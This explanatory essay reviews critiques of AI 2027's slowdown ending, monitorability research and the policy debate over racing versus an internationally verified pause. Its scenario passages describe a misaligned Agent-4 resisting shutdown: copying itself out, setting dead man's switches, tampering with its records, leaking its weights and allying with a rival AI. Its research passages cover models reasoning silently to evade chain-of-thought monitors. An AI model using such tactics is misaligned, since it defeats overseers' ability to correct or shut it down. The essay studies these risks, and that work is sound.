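Agent-4 is brilliant, hostile to OpenBrain's plans and in charge of the company's cybersecurity. Yet it hardly resists when people lock its memory and then shut it down. Harms points out that a real Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to copy itself out of the datacentre as a precaution and to set up dead man's switches that would trigger if OpenBrain shut it down. It could also campaign for legal personhood and offer its services to any country willing to host it.

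A reader who put a similar objection to Kokotajlo online suggested quieter methods. Agent-4 could let a competitor steal it and blame the difficulty of defending against hackers, or it could leak embarrassing facts about the employees who wanted to slow down. The reader also doubted that OpenBrain could prepare to lock the memory bank without Agent-4 noticing.

Kokotajlo said he had considered the problem and decided not to change the story. He reasoned that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but much weaker at office politics, that the committee might lock the memory before Agent-4 heard about the decision, and that trying to escape while people were already gathering evidence would be extremely risky. The last point has some merit because OpenBrain would react far more harshly to an attempted escape than to some lies about research, and outside the datacentre Agent-4 would have much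 less computing power than its rivals.

In his other answer, he conceded more. He said that if Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble, the race ending would follow, so the objection was a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely. He called it the best objection the team had received. None of the reader's suggested moves had come up in the team's war games, though he acknowledged that the players might have lacked imagination. In January 2026 he went further and called it a flaw in the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

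### What if Agent-4 fights back?

He made that admission in a comment on Steven Veld's AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Veld changes two main assumptions from AI 2027. OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 makes plans in case OpenBrain tries to shut it down.

The competition pushes companies to release their AIs early. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital's software, and four patients die. The public outcry makes the government more alert, so it is better prepared when the memo about Agent-4 leaks. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has formed an alliance with China's misaligned AI. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the merged company's AI, to test each other. Agent-4 has tampered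 with its own records, so the results are ambiguous, but the President has it shut down anyway.

The shutdown comes too late because Agent-4 has already hidden copies of itself around the world. In November it publishes its weights online. It tells dozens of governments that America shut it down for refusing to serve American power. Over a dozen countries start using it, and some put it in charge of their weapons. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, the AIs negotiate a deal that gives the Chinese AI half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of America and its allies. To keep the peace until Consensus-1 is ready, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months.

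People survive again, but they lose three quarters of space. Veld was surprised that his story ended so much like the slowdown ending. He had tried two other endings and run into problems with both, and he wasn't sure whether this reflected something real or just his lack of imagination. He had also borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the similarity is weak evidence that such a bargain is likely. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in the team's war games.

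Veld's scenario shows that shutting down Agent-4 may not be enough. In it, another company already has an aligned AI, which saves people by negotiating for them. Having close rivals makes this more likely, since any one of them might succeed at alignment, but it also makes every company more reluctant to slow down. Veld says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Agent-4 fights harder in his version, but he also assumes a somewhat more competent government.

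### Can people still read what AIs think?

Even if Agent-4 gives in, the rest of the slowdown ending depends on Safer-1, which is safe to use only because people can read its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported an encouraging result: models weren't good at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. A model like that would have trouble keeping a plot out of its reasoning.

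By the end of the year the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and control what they do write. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent, though they called both measures imperfect. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reported that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

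凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

Doing maths silently is much easier than silently planning a takeover. A plot that lasted for months and involved thousands of copies would probably need notes or messages, which people could read. But Safer-1 would be far more capable than GPT-6 Astra and could presumably do much more reasoning without writing it down. OpenBrain couldn't solve this just by banning neuralese, because OpenAI found that ordinary improvements in a model's basic training also make it better at reasoning without words. To get an AI as readable as those of 2025, OpenBrain might have to accept one that speeds up research by much less than 20 times, and then the slowdown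 would set the company back more than it does in the story.

Harms also warns that reading an AI's thoughts can make them less trustworthy. OpenBrain doesn't directly train Safer-1 to have nice-looking thoughts, but it tries many training methods and keeps the ones whose models appear to have the right goals. Harms argues that if OpenBrain selects hard enough for AIs that seem safe, it will still end up favouring AIs that are good at seeming safe.

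*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that may reduce this risk. It rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about the answer it goes on to give. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning looks good to a monitor, so it gives the model no direct incentive to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. Safer-1 would be a harder case, because it would be much more capable and have goals of its own to protect.

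## The debate over racing, slowing and other options

A day after AI 2027 was published, a blogger named Sergey responded in *LessDoom*. He found the timeline plausible but objected to the two endings. He argued that if one ending leads to abundance and democracy and the other to everyone's death, most readers will ignore the disclaimers and take the good ending as a policy recommendation. He also complained that neither ending shows a Chinese lab winning, which he saw as the main danger of an American slowdown.

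He is right that the two endings can mislead. The slowdown ending delays superintelligence by only about four months before the President chooses to race, so neither ending shows what would happen if people really stopped. The endings also compare a race that goes badly with a slowdown that goes well, but the committee can't control how its choice turns out. Slowing down could lead to a Chinese victory or to a Safer-4 that only looks aligned, while racing could turn out fine if Agent-4 was innocent all along. AI 2027 may well be right that slowing down is the better choice, but the argument for it has to rest on the probabilities of these outcomes rather than on the two stories.

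### The case for racing

In a May 2025 interview, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). Vance, who had read AI 2027, said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

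Vance didn't reject a pause, but he had doubts about China. A treaty with inspections could address those doubts, but a slowdown by America alone couldn't.

Others have argued more confidently for racing, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) collects several examples. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. If they are right about the military stakes, coming second would be intolerable.

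A commenter on Sergey's post doubted that slowing down would let China win. When one side speeds up, the other has a reason to do the same, and Chinese leaders seemed to the commenter more worried about AI than American ones. If neither country can align its AI, it hardly matters which one builds it. A careless Chinese project would still be a good reason for a careful American project to finish first, but that doesn't justify racing at full speed, which isn't careful.

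### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman grant that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to survive. They argue that these assumptions, which motivate the race, are also what make it so dangerous.

If China believes that an American superintelligence would make even Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it has a strong reason to attack the American project before it is finished. America could avoid this danger if China hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race. America could try to hide the project, but that is very hard at such a scale. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no lead to use for safety work. Spying makes things worse, because if China can steal the technology, American spending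 also advances China's programme, and if it can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

If these assumptions hold, the AI would also be harder to control. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, because otherwise other countries would keep up or intervene. Such fast progress would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling it, and if it were as powerful as assumed, no army could stop it once it escaped. Even an obedient AI would give the few people in charge of it an overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country, which conflicts with the aim of defending democracy.

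Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both sides get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* points on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is the better choice when *p* is above one in nine.

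That threshold is low, but it depends on valuing a win alone at 2. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A president who feels sure of controlling the AI might value winning that highly. The people who would hold the new power may also not see its concentration as a drawback, even if their citizens would.

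Another of their examples shows why inspections matter. Suppose America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally bad, America will build it. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even though the AI was no safer.

### What if there is no single moment?

Both sides of this argument assume that superintelligence could arrive suddenly and soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts this assumption. Erdil sees roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree about whether AIs can keep improving AI research rapidly with a fixed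 supply of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence that they can is too weak, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause. A pause now would certainly have drawbacks, and he estimates about an 80% chance that it would prove unnecessary before 2029. But preparing for one, by developing inspection equipment or talking to China, has far smaller drawbacks and makes sense under either man's estimates. The two agreed that the world needs a plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty.

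Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to more than AI 2027's dates. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published twelve days after AI 2027, compares AI to electricity and the internet. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which leaves society many chances to intervene. They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They also think people can control AIs without aligning them, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard.

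If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the committee's vote matters much less. Whatever Agent-4 became inside its datacentre, people would still have to decide whether to let its successors advise ministers, plan factories or run weapons. People make all of these decisions in the race ending, but none of them saves anyone, because Agent-5 is already advising those people. So a lot depends on how persuasive an AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

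The AI 2027 team and proponents of the normal-technology view disagree less than they seem to. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, both camps agree that alignment is unsolved and that today's AIs shouldn't control datacentres, technology companies or government decisions. They also agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, perhaps catastrophically. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 secret and lets it run the company's cybersecurity, so even on the normal-technology view it has made serious mistakes before the vote.

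Narayanan has since said where his view might fail. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends it "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever better AIs, breaks the pattern. He wrote in a later note that people can stay in control as long as AI research has enough points where they must step in. A fully closed loop could end that, and he thinks regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the camps. He thinks people could gradually lose the ability to change course and pass a point of no return, though he doesn't expect a single yes-or-no moment.

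### Plan A and its alternatives

By July 2026, the authors' view of their two endings had become more definite. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* opens by stating that AI 2027 "predicted" either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, though AI 2027 left open whether the committee would hand its power to democratic institutions. The authors now also write that they don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone. The slowdown ending requires OpenBrain to have a lead and be willing to use that lead to slow down, so they have largely accepted the critics' doubts about it.

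*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends Plan A, which it calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, an American president proposes a deal to China in 2029. China accepts, partly because it shares the fear of losing control and partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it.

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal relies on tracking chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. Then they locate existing chips. Most are in enormous datacentres that are hard to hide, and sales records help find the rest. Finally, they move the chips to licensed sites that each side can inspect. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the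 remainder would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

All new training stops at first, but companies can keep running their existing models while inspectors install devices that detect new training. Research resumes in 2030, and companies publish almost everything except the models' weights, so that rivals and auditors can look for dangerous methods or hidden loyalties. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

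In 2035, when AIs match the best human experts in every field, the countries pause again and put those AIs to work on alignment under heavy guard. They resume progress toward superintelligence in 2040. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?* that each country also builds its new datacentres within easy reach of the other's military, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so both would lose them if the deal collapsed.

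Plan A differs from the slowdown ending in much more than length. In the slowdown ending, a small group works in secret, protects its lead by taking other companies' chips, and lets two superintelligences negotiate the peace. In Plan A, people negotiate before superintelligence exists, and America deliberately gives up its lead. Kokotajlo explained why he wants years instead of months in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said that researchers can't simply fix problems as they appear, because a misaligned AI may hide its faults. They may also have to stop and redo their work several times before they reach superintelligence. He said even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans had to do all the research themselves.

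The authors compare Plan A with several other courses America might take. The table gives Lifland's estimates of how likely each course is to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI if America attempts it from early 2029. It also gives the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each course actually happening.

| Plan | What it involves | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|
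| A | A verified international slowdown with open research | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotaging China's project and spending the time gained on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slowing down through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Racing at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Halting progress at the frontier for at least a few years | No estimate | No separate estimate |

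Plan D resembles the race ending, and the description of Plan C leads directly into the slowdown ending. Lifland has little confidence in the precise figures, but they show the chance of avoiding takeover rising by 15 percentage points from Plan D to Plan C, and by another 32 from Plan C to Plan A. On these estimates, the choice in AI 2027 is between the two worst options in the table.

Rodriguez and Cox put the odds of something like Plan A happening slightly higher, at 5–20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Lifland's figure implies a 28% chance of an AI takeover. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

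Max Hodak, who founded the brain-implant company Science Corporation, said that a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). He was answering Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who wants to pause frontier training, but the objection also applies to Plan A, which would stop training for a while. Kokotajlo's team replies that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large datacentres that owners can declare, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one. Inspectors would watch buildings, and people's conversations with AIs would stay private.

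That is a good answer for the next few years. But chips and algorithms keep improving, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, preventing such training might take authoritarian measures. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two. Hodak's objection is therefore stronger against a permanent halt than against a temporary one.

Scott Alexander also defends something like the slowdown ending as a fallback. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) rejects the idea that a careful company must stop even if everyone else keeps racing. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants the careful companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, and to use that time for alignment research with AIs that are almost superintelligent. A company that had already dropped out of the race couldn't take part. Grace (2026), in *Live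 disagreements with people around me*, worries much less about stopping too much. She thinks the downsides of overregulating AI are minuscule compared with those of underregulating it.

### The decision in late 2026

These arguments became urgent in November, when the AI 2027 team moved its forecasts back to 2027. Lifland and colleagues urged companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They warned that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

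Six days later, Patel (2026) published a similar warning in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. Without a slowdown, he sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Otherwise China could steal the technology halfway through an intelligence explosion, and it would then be too risky for the companies to slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong. This turns Vance's worry into an argument against racing, because a rival could steal the lead.

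Not everyone accepts the evidence behind these calls. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, and warns against plans that work only if it arrives then. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned and redacted the METR report shortly before selling shares to the public.

An industry-wide pause also faces a legal obstacle, because antitrust law is meant to prevent companies from agreeing not to compete, whatever their motives. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal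 agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

Governments could solve that problem, and America and China are talking, though they are still far from allowing inspectors into each other's datacentres. After a summit in September, the US announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

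Several features of the scenario's October 2027 are already present. If METR is right, AI is speeding up AI research considerably. Real models have behaved recklessly during tests, respected researchers are asking for a pause, and the main argument against one is fear of China. But no AI yet outperforms the best human researchers in every area, and investigators have found no AI plot. The authors no longer expect any company to have much of a lead that it could give up by slowing down.

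There is also no real equivalent of the Oversight Committee. In AI 2027, six of its ten members can stop the leading project in a single vote. A pause in 2026 would require either several rival companies to agree while a court considers whether they are allowed to, or a government to order all of them to stop.
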